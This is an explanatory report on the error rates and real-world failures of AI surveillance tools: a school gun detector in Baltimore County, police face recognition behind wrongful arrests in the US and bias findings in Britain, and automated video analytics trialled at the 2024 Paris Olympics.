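The figures put an upper limit on how often the system detected an unauthorized gun. Such a gun would surely require a call to the police, so fewer than 1% of the forwarded alerts can have involved one. Unless Omnilert's staff mistakenly dismissed some real guns, that is fewer than one in 2,500 of the objects the software originally flagged. The true share may be much lower, because a call to the police doesn't mean that anyone had a gun.

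People also disagree about what counts as a false positive. Charles County, another Maryland district, installed Omnilert in 2023. Two years later, its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, said it had not had any false positives, but he also described contacting parents when the system flagged students playing with toy weapons. He evidently counts a toy gun as a correct detection. That is reasonable for judging the classifier, but it is a false alarm for a school deciding whether it needs armed officers. Other alarms are harder to defend by either standard. A Pennsylvania school switched off a rival product because it flagged binders and water bottles, according to Direct Message News' *AI mistook a Doritos bag for a gun* (2026).

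Whether the false alarms are worth it also depends on how many real guns the system has found. The district and the police told a county councilman, Julian Jones, about cases in which the system had "helped prevent bad outcomes", but in its statement the district didn't give a number or say whether any of the cases involved a gun.

### Bias, training and who controls an alert

The Inspector General's office began its investigation after complaints that the system was ineffective and targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. Allen and his three friends are Black. In November 2025 the office reported that Omnilert "did not show any bias" in flagging Allen, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not take race or gender into account.

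A gun detector that is given no information about race could still make more mistakes about some students than others. This could happen, for instance, if the contrast between a hand and a dark object depends on skin colour. Zech and colleagues' network could similarly identify which hospital an X-ray came from, although nothing had been put in the image for that purpose. Testing for bias would require comparing the rates of false flags for different groups of students. The investigators found no evidence of bias, but a single incident could hardly have provided that comparison.

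Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still thinks bias played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the students had been white. That is a separate question about how people use the alerts, and researchers could not answer it by testing the software.

The office was more critical of the training. Officials said administrators had received in-person training before the system went live but had no attendance records, so investigators could not confirm it. The district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

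The district's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by going to the school's police officer, but later clarified that administrators should work directly with the central safety office. Investigators found that the procedures allowed a cancelled alert to reach the police as a possible active threat. Once the police are involved, the district loses control over the alert, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

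The Inspector General recommended training twice a year for senior school staff and police, and a review of how many people receive the alerts. The office also wanted staff to view the alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see the same thing. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had already retrained administrators and police.

Cutting the number of recipients may help more than the training. If each of 15 recipients had a one in 10,000 chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police, 2,000 cancelled alerts would lead to about three calls. In Charles County, only the security team gets the alerts. "Principals are not security experts," Stoddard told The Baltimore Banner. The Baltimore County spokeswoman noted that her district has many more students, so a small team there would have more alerts to review.

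None of the announced changes affects the classifier or its threshold. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, the system flagged a possible gun at Parkville High School. The school moved students to another area, and police found no threat, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The police finding doesn't establish what the camera recorded, which could have been a harmless object, a toy, or a real gun carried by someone who left before police arrived.

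### The students' lawsuit

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. The students accuse the police of unlawful stops and searches, the school officials of failing to put adequate procedures in place, and Omnilert of negligence. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

According to the lawsuit, school officials used the system with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). Taken literally, this is too strong, because the district did have a procedure for reviewing alerts, and it worked within two minutes. But the district had no reliable way to make sure that nobody acted on an alert after the reviewers had cancelled it.

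The students want damages and an order barring the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. This would address the Kenwood failure more directly than more training, because the dispatcher could have seen the cancellation even though the principal had missed it, provided the caller said the report came from an Omnilert alert.

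Omnilert has apologized for the fear that the students and their families felt, and a spokesperson said the company was looking at the suit, according to Bot Mutiny. According to the lawsuit, the system is still running at Kenwood.

### A missed gun in Nashville

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a gun its software didn't flag. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. The school's Omnilert system was running but gave no alert before the shooting started, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*.

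The company says the gunman wasn't close enough to the cameras. The farther a gun is from a camera, the fewer pixels it takes up. If a camera image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a space 20 metres across, a handgun 20 centimetres long spans about 19 pixels. At twice the distance, it spans about 10 and may be hard to distinguish from a phone. A gun inside a bag or under a coat doesn't appear in the image.

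It is therefore unclear whether the system confidently missed the gun, that is, whether it gave a low score to a gun that was visible. The gun may never have been visible on camera, just as some cancers that surface between screening rounds were never visible on the mammogram. Telling these cases apart would require the footage and the scores for any frames in which the gun appeared.

In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student whom the gunman injured, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system, according to the Nashville television station WTVF. He argues that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and whether the weapon is visible. These claims, too, remain unproven. For a school, the outcome is much the same whether the classifier misjudged a visible gun or the cameras never had a clear view of it. Sensitivity measured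 on clear pictures of guns would therefore be a poor guide to how many armed people the whole system would catch.

One shooting can't provide such a figure either. A school could get a rough estimate by having someone carry a replica gun past its cameras at different distances and times of day, and counting the alerts. Lowering the threshold might catch more of the distant guns, but it would also give Omnilert's staff more harmless objects to check. In Baltimore County, they probably already check at least 68 a day.

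## Police face recognition in the United States and Britain

Face recognition software judges whether two photographs show the same person. Police often use it to compare one photograph with millions of others, and the more comparisons it makes, the more likely it is that someone else's photograph will get a high score.

### From a face to a list of numbers

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) describes the usual steps in face recognition. King, a biometrics researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, wrote it for the lawyers of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested. The software finds and resizes the face in the probe, the image that police submit. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and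 dissimilar ones for photographs of different people.

A list of numbers is also a vector, so one can picture each template as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A common way to compare two templates, a and b, is to take the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Real templates usually have hundreds of numbers, but if they had only two, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96. As with mammography software, each company uses its own scale, and King notes that a score doesn't translate directly into a statistical degree of confidence.

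Police usually run a one-to-many search, which compares a face with every face in a database, whereas a phone that unlocks for its owner compares one pair of faces. In a retrospective search, the probe is a stored image, such as a still from a shop's security camera, and the database may hold mugshots or driving licence photographs. In live face recognition, software compares each face that passes a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. British officers can also photograph someone in front of them and search for that face, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page.

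Some systems show only faces whose similarity scores reach a threshold, and may show none. Others show a fixed number of the closest faces, however low their scores. These systems return candidates even when the person isn't in the database, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, puts their false positive identification rate at 100%, as King notes.

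### Why the size of the database matters

Let f be the probability that a wrong face reaches the threshold when the software compares it with the probe. The face stays below the threshold with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, N wrong faces all stay below it with probability (1 − f)^N. The search therefore returns at least one wrong face with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

An error rate of one in a million per comparison sounds very safe, but it isn't safe in a large database:

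| Wrong faces in the database | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 19 million | nearly 100% | 19 |
| 49 million | nearly 100% | 49 |
| 60 billion | nearly 100% | 60,000 |

The last three rows correspond to real databases. British police search more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Michigan's database held about 49 million images in 2019. Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs from websites and social media, has more than 60 billion, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Searching databases this large requires error rates much lower than one in a million, which these systems may have.

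The comparisons aren't independent. A database may hold several photographs of one person, and a blurred probe may resemble many people at once, so false matches tend to come in groups. This makes the figures in the middle column too high, but it doesn't change the averages in the last column.

In British tests of live face recognition, a larger watchlist led to more false matches. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the country's measurement institute, tested NEC's NeoFace software for two police forces. With a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the software falsely matched one passer-by in 6,000 to a watchlist of 10,000 faces, Computer Weekly reports. With a watchlist of 1,000, the rate was one in 60,000. These rates fit the formula for rare errors and imply about one false match per 60 million comparisons.

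### The best match among millions

Searching millions of faces for the closest match favors wrong faces with high scores, much as the hill climb in Avida favored high-scoring errors. Ranking has this effect even when the software has no fault.

Suppose the scores of wrong faces follow a bell curve. The best of 10,000 wrong faces will typically score about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 49 million about 5.6. If the probe is sharp and the right person scores 8 standard deviations above the average, he will come first in either database. But if blur lowers his score to 4.5, there is about a 3% chance that any of the 10,000 wrong faces will outrank him, while about 170 of the 49 million will. If he isn't in the database at all, the top of the list will contain only the highest-scoring wrong faces.

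A police search can only select from existing faces, whereas the hill climb could keep altering an image to raise its score. The selected faces also tend to look like the suspect to people, unlike SPOOF's nearly black images, so a person's visual check is less independent of the software than it appears.

### Robert Williams, ninth on the list

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security camera recorded him from a distance, with a baseball cap and shadow covering part of his face. King estimates that the face in the probe image measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Companies had told him that some products could work reliably with 35 pixels between the eyes if the lighting and angle were nearly ideal. When an image has fewer pixels than the network expects, the software estimates the missing ones from their neighbours.

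An examiner at the Michigan State Police searched the state's 49 million images with algorithms from two companies, Rank One Computing and NEC. Each algorithm returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams was ninth on Rank One's list, and he was not on NEC's. Neither algorithm returned his current licence photograph, which was also in the database. The examiner also used an FBI system, which returned no candidates.

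So the software had hardly singled Williams out. The examiner chose him from the list by eye, although she rated the probe image as poor and recorded that the ears, eyebrows, hairline and jawline, among other features, were hidden or unclear. Her supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it.

Nearly all the names on a list of 243 must be wrong, however good the software is. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said the technology would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it by itself. The state police warned Detroit in capital letters that the result was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

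The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, helped Williams sue, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) describes what Detroit police did next. The police did not ask for the similarity score or the other candidates. A detective put Williams's photograph among five others and showed them to a security consultant who had seen the thief only in the same video. Another detective had told her about the face recognition match, and she looked at a still from the video while she chose. A salesperson who had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds never took part.

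The consultant picked Williams, but this added almost no evidence, because the software had already selected him for his resemblance to the man in the blurred image, and the detective then asked the consultant which of six men resembled that same man. In the warrant request, the detective wrote that face recognition had produced a "hit". According to the complaint, he didn't disclose that the image was poor or that the consultant was not an eyewitness. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

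It is unclear whether this was a confident error, because the state police left the score out of their report to Detroit. A system that always returns a fixed number of candidates can cause a wrongful arrest even when every candidate has a mediocre score.

### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In spring 2025 someone used fake identification to defraud banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the photographs on the fake IDs through Clearview AI. The software returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

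Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs for its search, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He also said that the photograph on a fake ID doesn't necessarily show the person using it. Even a perfect match would only have identified the face on the card, so better recognition might not have prevented the error, as with the tampered mammograms.

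A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media photographs and driving licence, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Lipps argues in her lawsuit that her build, face and tattoos visibly differed from the suspect's, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). PPC Land writes that the Fargo police did not contact her before the arrest.

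*Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) gives the police timeline. Officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee on 14 July 2025, and she reached the jail in Fargo on 30 October. Zibolski said his department did not learn she was in custody until 5 December. It released her just before Christmas, after her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Tennessee had held her for part of those months over alleged probation violations in an earlier, unrelated case, but her detention began with the fraud charges.

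Zibolski initially defended the arrest by saying that a prosecutor and a judge had both reviewed the case and found probable cause. But neither could be expected to notice that West Fargo had searched the wrong photograph unless the detective's file showed this. Zibolski later admitted errors and temporarily barred his officers from using other police departments' face recognition. Lipps is seeking $10 million from the city. Its lawyers deny her allegations and have asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

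### A 93% match, and the number of known cases

Police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, in 2024 after face recognition gave a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. In the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), his lawyers say he had never been to the city where the crime took place, and that police withheld evidence of his innocence when they applied for a warrant.

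Of the documented arrests, Dillon's comes closest to a high-confidence false positive. The 93% score measures how similar the two photographs are, not the probability that they show the same man. If one wrong face in a million scored 93% or more against a given probe photograph, a database of 10 million faces would contain about ten of them. At most one person could be the culprit, and the score does not depend on how many faces the police searched.

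CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported over a dozen US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition as of June 2026. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* gives a similar count. Both include only cases that became public. The true number is probably higher, because a suspect who pleads guilty or can't prove an alibi is unlikely to be counted. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches.

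Another case is before a federal court in Kentucky. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Florence's policy treated matches only as leads, according to Osorio's complaint. If the allegations are true, the policy failed to prevent a wrongful arrest, as the printed warning did in Detroit.

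### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 and paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Under the settlement, Detroit police can no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. They also cannot rely on a photo line-up that directly follows such a result, and they need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before holding a line-up.

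The line-up rule addresses the main weakness in Williams's case. If a search has already selected someone for looking like the thief, an honest witness may well pick him too. Evidence such as a phone's location or a car's number plate can also be wrong, but it is more useful because it does not depend on what the suspect looks like. According to the complaint, Detroit police already had a number plate associated with the thief, and it had no connection to Williams.

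Examiners must also disclose anything that made a search less reliable, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. In Williams's case that would have included the hidden features and the poor image. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they used face recognition, and that a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The settlement requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which Detroit police used the technology to get an arrest warrant.

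These rules would probably have prevented Williams's arrest. They might have prevented Lipps's as well, since the Fargo detective's comparison of photographs would hardly count as independent evidence. They don't stop the software from returning the wrong people, and they only work if a department follows them. Detroit police had introduced face recognition rules before they arrested Williams, and the complaint alleges that the detective ignored them.

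### Good photographs and unequal errors

Face recognition can be extremely accurate with good photographs. *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches* (King, 2023) quotes a NIST finding about searches of databases of 12 million people. When the photographs were good portraits and the right person was in the database, the best algorithms failed to rank that person first only about 0.1% of the time. A search of a large database can therefore still be useful if the right face scores far above all the others.

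The image from the Shinola shop was much worse than any in the NIST tests that King lists. The distance between the eyes averaged 113 pixels in the mugshots and 38 in the webcam pictures, the lowest average of the five sets. King knew of no large evaluation at 17 to 20 pixels. He explains that as resolution falls, the scores of true matches fall towards the highest scores of wrong faces. The 0.1% figure therefore doesn't show how accurate a search like the one in Detroit would be.

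Error rates also differ between groups of people. In 2019 NIST reported that false positive rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The tests used good photographs, so poor surveillance footage can't explain the gap. NIST found that algorithms varied a good deal, and the figures do not describe every current product.

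King's research with Kevin Bowyer of the University of Notre Dame suggests how such a gap can arise. In their tests, pairs of photographs of African Americans tended to score higher than those of white Americans, both when the two photographs showed the same person and when they didn't. Using one threshold for everyone therefore produced more false matches among African Americans. King and Bowyer found that skin tone plays a role but could not establish that it is the only cause. In St. Gallen, a single threshold similarly gave different results on different makes of mammography machine.

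Multiplying f by ten in the formula has almost the same effect as making the database ten times larger. With a watchlist of 10,000 and an f of one in a million, 1% of searches produce a false match. For a group with an f of one in 100,000, 9.5% of searches do.

### Searching Britain's custody photographs

The National Physical Laboratory later tested the search tool for the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs from forces across Britain. It measured the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the rates for white, Asian and Black people. The laboratory also reported separate rates for Black men and Black women.

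| Person in the probe | False positive identification rate | Searches per false positive |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 25 |
| Black | 5.5% | 18 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 250 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 10 |

A search for a Black woman was thus about 25 times as likely to return a wrong face as a search for a Black man. Averaging over men and women hides most of this difference.

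The rates apply to a lower threshold setting, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Wilding and Boffey found that police forces successfully lobbied to keep a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The forces had reason to worry about missed matches, but a longer list of suspects isn't evidence of more correct matches, and the incorrect ones affected some groups much more than others.

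The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, announced in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm that had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests. It planned further tests early in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had learned of the earlier algorithm's bias only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

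### Live cameras in British streets

The laboratory's results for live face recognition were better. At a threshold of 0.6, it found no statistically significant difference in NeoFace's performance between ethnic groups or between men and women. At the slightly lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, there were more false positives, and they disproportionately affected Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. But a stricter threshold leaves fewer errors to compare, so the result at 0.6 doesn't prove that the error rates were equal.

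London's Metropolitan Police increasingly uses live face recognition. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces in 2025 and gave 12 false alerts, or about one per 250,000 faces, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. At the rate the laboratory found with a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000, there would have been about 500 false alerts. A higher threshold or better camera positions might account for much of the difference.

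The Met also reported 962 arrests from live deployments in the year to September 2025 in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The deployments produced ten false alerts in that period. If each arrest followed a correct alert for a different person, at least about 99% of the alerts were correct, a far better record than that of the gun detector in Baltimore County.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on who walked past the cameras. If the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time if half the passers-by were Black, and about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were. The make-up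 of the watchlist also matters, because the software is more likely to confuse people who look alike. Ten alerts are enough to justify a closer look, but too few to measure the size of any bias.

Other forces report few or no false alerts. Sussex Police called the technology "100 percent" accurate after 180,000 faces and 61 correct alerts, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. At the Met's rate, scanning 180,000 faces would produce fewer than one false alert on average, so Sussex's software may be no better than the Met's. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists five city-centre deployments between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, which scanned about 114,000 faces and produced 55 alerts and 14 arrests. The force recorded 52 alerts as confirmed true and three as true but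 unconfirmed. Someone who walks away before officers can check their identity might be a wanted person or a false match, so a count of zero false alerts can depend on how a force classifies such cases.

By contrast, a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations produced one false alert and no correct ones in its first 330,000 face scans, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial eventually scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, and that face recognition led directly to no arrests. In Croydon, south London, the Met's fixed cameras scanned a similar number of people, about 470,000, and its officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

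The rail trial's false alert rate was no worse than the Met's, but it produced fewer correct alerts. Perhaps fewer people on the watchlist used the stations, or the cameras failed to recognize those who did. Either way, if a force reported only false alerts per face scanned, the rail trial would look as successful as Croydon.

The benefits are real but hard to measure. The Met says that more than 1,000 of the first roughly 1,400 people it arrested through live face recognition were charged or cautioned, and that over a quarter of the arrests in the year to September 2025 were of people linked to violence against women and girls. One arrest in Croydon led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. Some of these people might have escaped arrest without the cameras, but ordinary police work might have found others, and the arrest totals don't separate the two groups.

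The totals also leave out wanted people whom the software failed to recognize. To measure how many it misses, police can put volunteers on a test watchlist and have them walk past the cameras in crowds, in poor light and with their faces partly covered.

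## Automated video surveillance at the Paris Olympics

For the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, France tried software meant to detect events, such as a person on railway tracks or an unattended bag, rather than particular people, as live face recognition does. The most detailed account of its performance is the official Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee included members of parliament, outside experts and representatives of the organizations that used the software. Those organizations also supplied most of the report's figures.

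### What the law allowed

A law of 19 May 2023 authorized the experiment until 31 March 2025, but only to protect sports, cultural and recreational events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree listed eight things the software could detect: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people or vehicles in a forbidden or sensitive area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density, and fires.

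The law banned face recognition and other biometric techniques, which identify people by their physical or behavioural characteristics. An alert could draw someone's attention to a camera, but it could not by itself justify any decision about a person.

The Paris police, the national railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part in the experiment. The first three used software from Wintics, while Cannes used a product from Videtics, a competitor. At its largest, the experiment covered about 800 cameras. SNCF alone has around 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, so software that picks out the images worth looking at is appealing.

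The software did not learn from the footage it analysed. Before an event, staff drew a detection zone on each camera's picture and set thresholds, such as more than ten people in the zone at a density above five per square metre. Each alert gave the camera, the time and the type of event detected. It had no confidence score, so nobody can tell from the results whether the errors were confident. It also didn't mark the part of the image that had triggered it. RATP would have liked such a mark, but SNCF preferred its staff to judge the image for themselves.

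### Results for each type of event

The police figures below are from the Paralympics, RATP's are from the Olympics, and SNCF's cover six events over 56 days.

| Type of event | Alerts | Share correct | Committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | RATP 1,546; SNCF 893 | 79%; 74% | Generally satisfactory |
| Wrong direction | Police 21 | 100% | Generally satisfactory |
| Crowd density | Police 401; RATP 346 | 90%; 88% | Generally satisfactory |
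| Crowd movement | Police 2 | 100% | Uncertain |
| Abandoned object | SNCF 629; RATP 193 | 33%; 22% | Uneven |
| Weapon | Cannes, no count | No figure | Uneven |
| Fire | Police 7 | 57% | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground | No count | No figure | Very unsatisfactory |

SNCF also reported that over 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but this doesn't fit its other figures. At that rate, at most 197 alerts were false. SNCF counted 168 false alerts for abandoned objects at the Olympics, so at most 29 could have been false intrusion alerts. It counted 233 false intrusion alerts over all six events, so at least 204 would have to come from the other five, which produced only 179 intrusion alerts in total.

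Most of the correct alerts were of no practical use. The software flags anyone in a forbidden area, including maintenance workers who are supposed to be there. During the Olympics, RATP received 2,085 alerts, of which 1,569 were correct. Its staff considered 14 worth passing to the security control room. Eleven were intrusions, two were abandoned objects and one was a dense crowd. The Paris police found a larger share of their alerts useful, and their command room acted on 55 of 431.

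All the percentages in the table are positive predictive values, so they don't measure how many events the software missed. Users rarely checked for missed events, although the Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked them to review a sample of footage. It also wanted staff to stage events, for instance by leaving a bag on a platform. At the committee's request, the police checked one day's results at Vaires-sur-Marne, the water-sports venue. The two patrols that the software had detected in a restricted area were the only ones that had gone there.

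High thresholds make the lack of data on misses more serious. RATP set the minimum speed for a crowd movement so high that it received no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics. All five of SNCF's density alerts during the Games were correct, but a strict threshold could produce that result even if the system missed many crowded places. When SNCF looked into crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July, it found that none of the cameras set up to measure density had been positioned to see it.

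### Why abandoned bags were harder than trespassers

Intrusion, wrong-way travel and crowd density depend on where people are, which way they are moving and how many there are, all of which a camera can often show. Whether a bag is abandoned depends on whether its owner has left it, and the owner may be standing just outside the picture.

The software could wrongly flag a bag as abandoned even when its owner was in the picture, if the owner was sitting down, wearing clothes the colour of the floor, or standing with their legs hidden behind the luggage. It made the opposite error when a stranger stopped beside a bag that really was abandoned. It could not tell the stranger from the owner because the law did not allow it to match people, even by the colour of their clothes. More accurate recognition of bags would not solve this problem.

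The software was also poor at recognizing objects. Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, 94 were for station furniture and 35 for reflections, puddles or other effects of the surroundings. Another 81 correctly identified unattended objects, but these were cleaning equipment. Only 21 alerts, or 8%, were relevant. The software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, notably homeless people, for abandoned objects.

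SNCF found it hard to specify what counts as a crowd gathering or dispersing rapidly, and the software could mistake a group walking calmly in one direction for a crowd in a rush. Falls were also ambiguous, because a person on the ground may have chosen to lie there. But the fall detector made cruder mistakes too. The version the Paris police tried confused people with any object of similar size, so they dropped it before putting it into regular use, and the one in Cannes once mistook the pavement for a person.

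The fire detectors reacted to car headlights, police lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise or sunset. A fire is much easier to define than an abandoned bag, so these were failures of recognition.

Only Cannes tried weapon detection, because Wintics had decided its own software wasn't good enough at it. During the film festival in May 2024, an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose could set off an alert in the software used there, which also missed some guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. It did better at later events, where it spotted soldiers' weapons and children's toy pistols, but it still confused weapons with bag straps and pushchairs.

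### Rain, camera height and crowds

Some failures came from distribution shifts. Staff had adjusted the software in fine weather and had to switch some cameras off temporarily when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics. At the Gare du Nord, puddles and furniture added for the Games caused false alerts. A knock could also turn a camera so that its detection zone covered the wrong place.

Differences between the suppliers' training data and the sites had similar effects. The Comité d'évaluation explains that detection depends on how large people appear in the training images, and people look smaller from a high or distant camera. False alerts were generally rarer when the camera was closer. SNCF's cleaning machines were probably another gap in the training data, and the committee suggests training the software on such equipment.

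Dense crowds cause a different problem because people hide one another. The Paris police had mounted their cameras high up, and the software struggled to count people packed closely together. Cameras mounted too low didn't work well either, because they didn't show whole bodies. Training on more pictures of crowds might improve the estimates, but it can't reveal someone who isn't visible. Darkness also removes information. The software was supposed to work at night with infrared cameras, but it performed much worse then, and most trespassing on railway tracks happens at night.

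Perspective caused many false intrusion alerts even when the software had detected the person correctly. When someone stands on a platform, their head and chest may overlap the tracks in the camera's image. If the detection zone includes that area, the software reports a person on the tracks. Staff can fix this by redrawing the zone, without changing the classifier.

The rain, new furniture, displaced cameras and unfamiliar camera heights are distribution shifts. Crowding and darkness can also be distribution shifts if the training data contained few such scenes, but they would make detection difficult even for software trained on many of them. Abandoned objects, crowd movements and falls were poorly defined from the start, so changes in the weather or the cameras would not fully explain the software's results in detecting them.

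### An alert every 30 seconds

Because thresholds were too low at the festival in Cannes, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts over 13 days, or about one every 30 seconds around the clock. One police officer was on duty at a time, and the officers processed 25,639 of the alerts, leaving nearly a third. None of the alerts required anyone to go and look. The gun detector in Baltimore County probably flagged far fewer objects a day, even though it had about 400 times as many cameras.

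For its later events, the city raised the thresholds, chose lower cameras and worked more closely with Videtics. The officers, who had found the first trial discouraging, were much more satisfied. Even so, only one alert sent police to the scene, for what turned out to be a blunt katana won at a funfair.

Other users also reduced false alerts by redrawing zones and limiting how often a camera could repeat the same alert. RATP settled on a minimum of 30 seconds between repeats, because a longer gap might have hidden a new event. Staff could not pause a camera that kept raising false alarms on their own, because an interior ministry official had to be present when settings were changed.

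At SNCF and RATP, staff checked alerts against neighbouring cameras before calling for help. In April 2024, before the Games, one SNCF operator said the false alerts didn't bother him because he could always see the reason for them. His colleagues were less positive about the abandoned-object alerts.

The software led to very few interventions. The Comité d'évaluation counts one by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, six of them for intrusions. In one case, an alert drew an operator's attention to a person climbing under a locomotive on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. RATP staff passed 62 alerts to their control room over the whole experiment. RATP describes all 62 as interventions, but the committee says only a few led to one.

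The Games may have been a poor test of the software's usefulness, because the many police officers and stewards present would usually notice a problem first. The software was most useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it watched a large uninhabited area that had no permanent patrols but that officers on bicycles could reach quickly. SNCF left the software off in stations where staff would arrive too late to act on an alert.

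### Users, regulators and critics

Five of SNCF's six video operators said in an internal survey that they wanted to continue, and the head of the Paris police told parliament that he strongly favoured renewing the experiment. But during the Olympics, one of his officers called the software "perhaps the future, not the present". Wintics acknowledged that its fall detection was poor and said this had been clear when the state bought the software.

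Police wanted to use the software in response to incidents as well as at planned events. During the Olympics, a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables three nights in a row. Before they knew the cause, the police considered using intrusion detection, but doubted that the law permitted it. People watching the camera footage eventually identified the animal.

In 2019 the data-protection authority, the CNIL, warned that experiments should not serve to accustom people to intrusive surveillance. In 2022 it argued that only a specific law could authorize such systems, and it later called even an experimental deployment a turning point. The CNIL made all these statements before the trial, so they are not judgements of its results.

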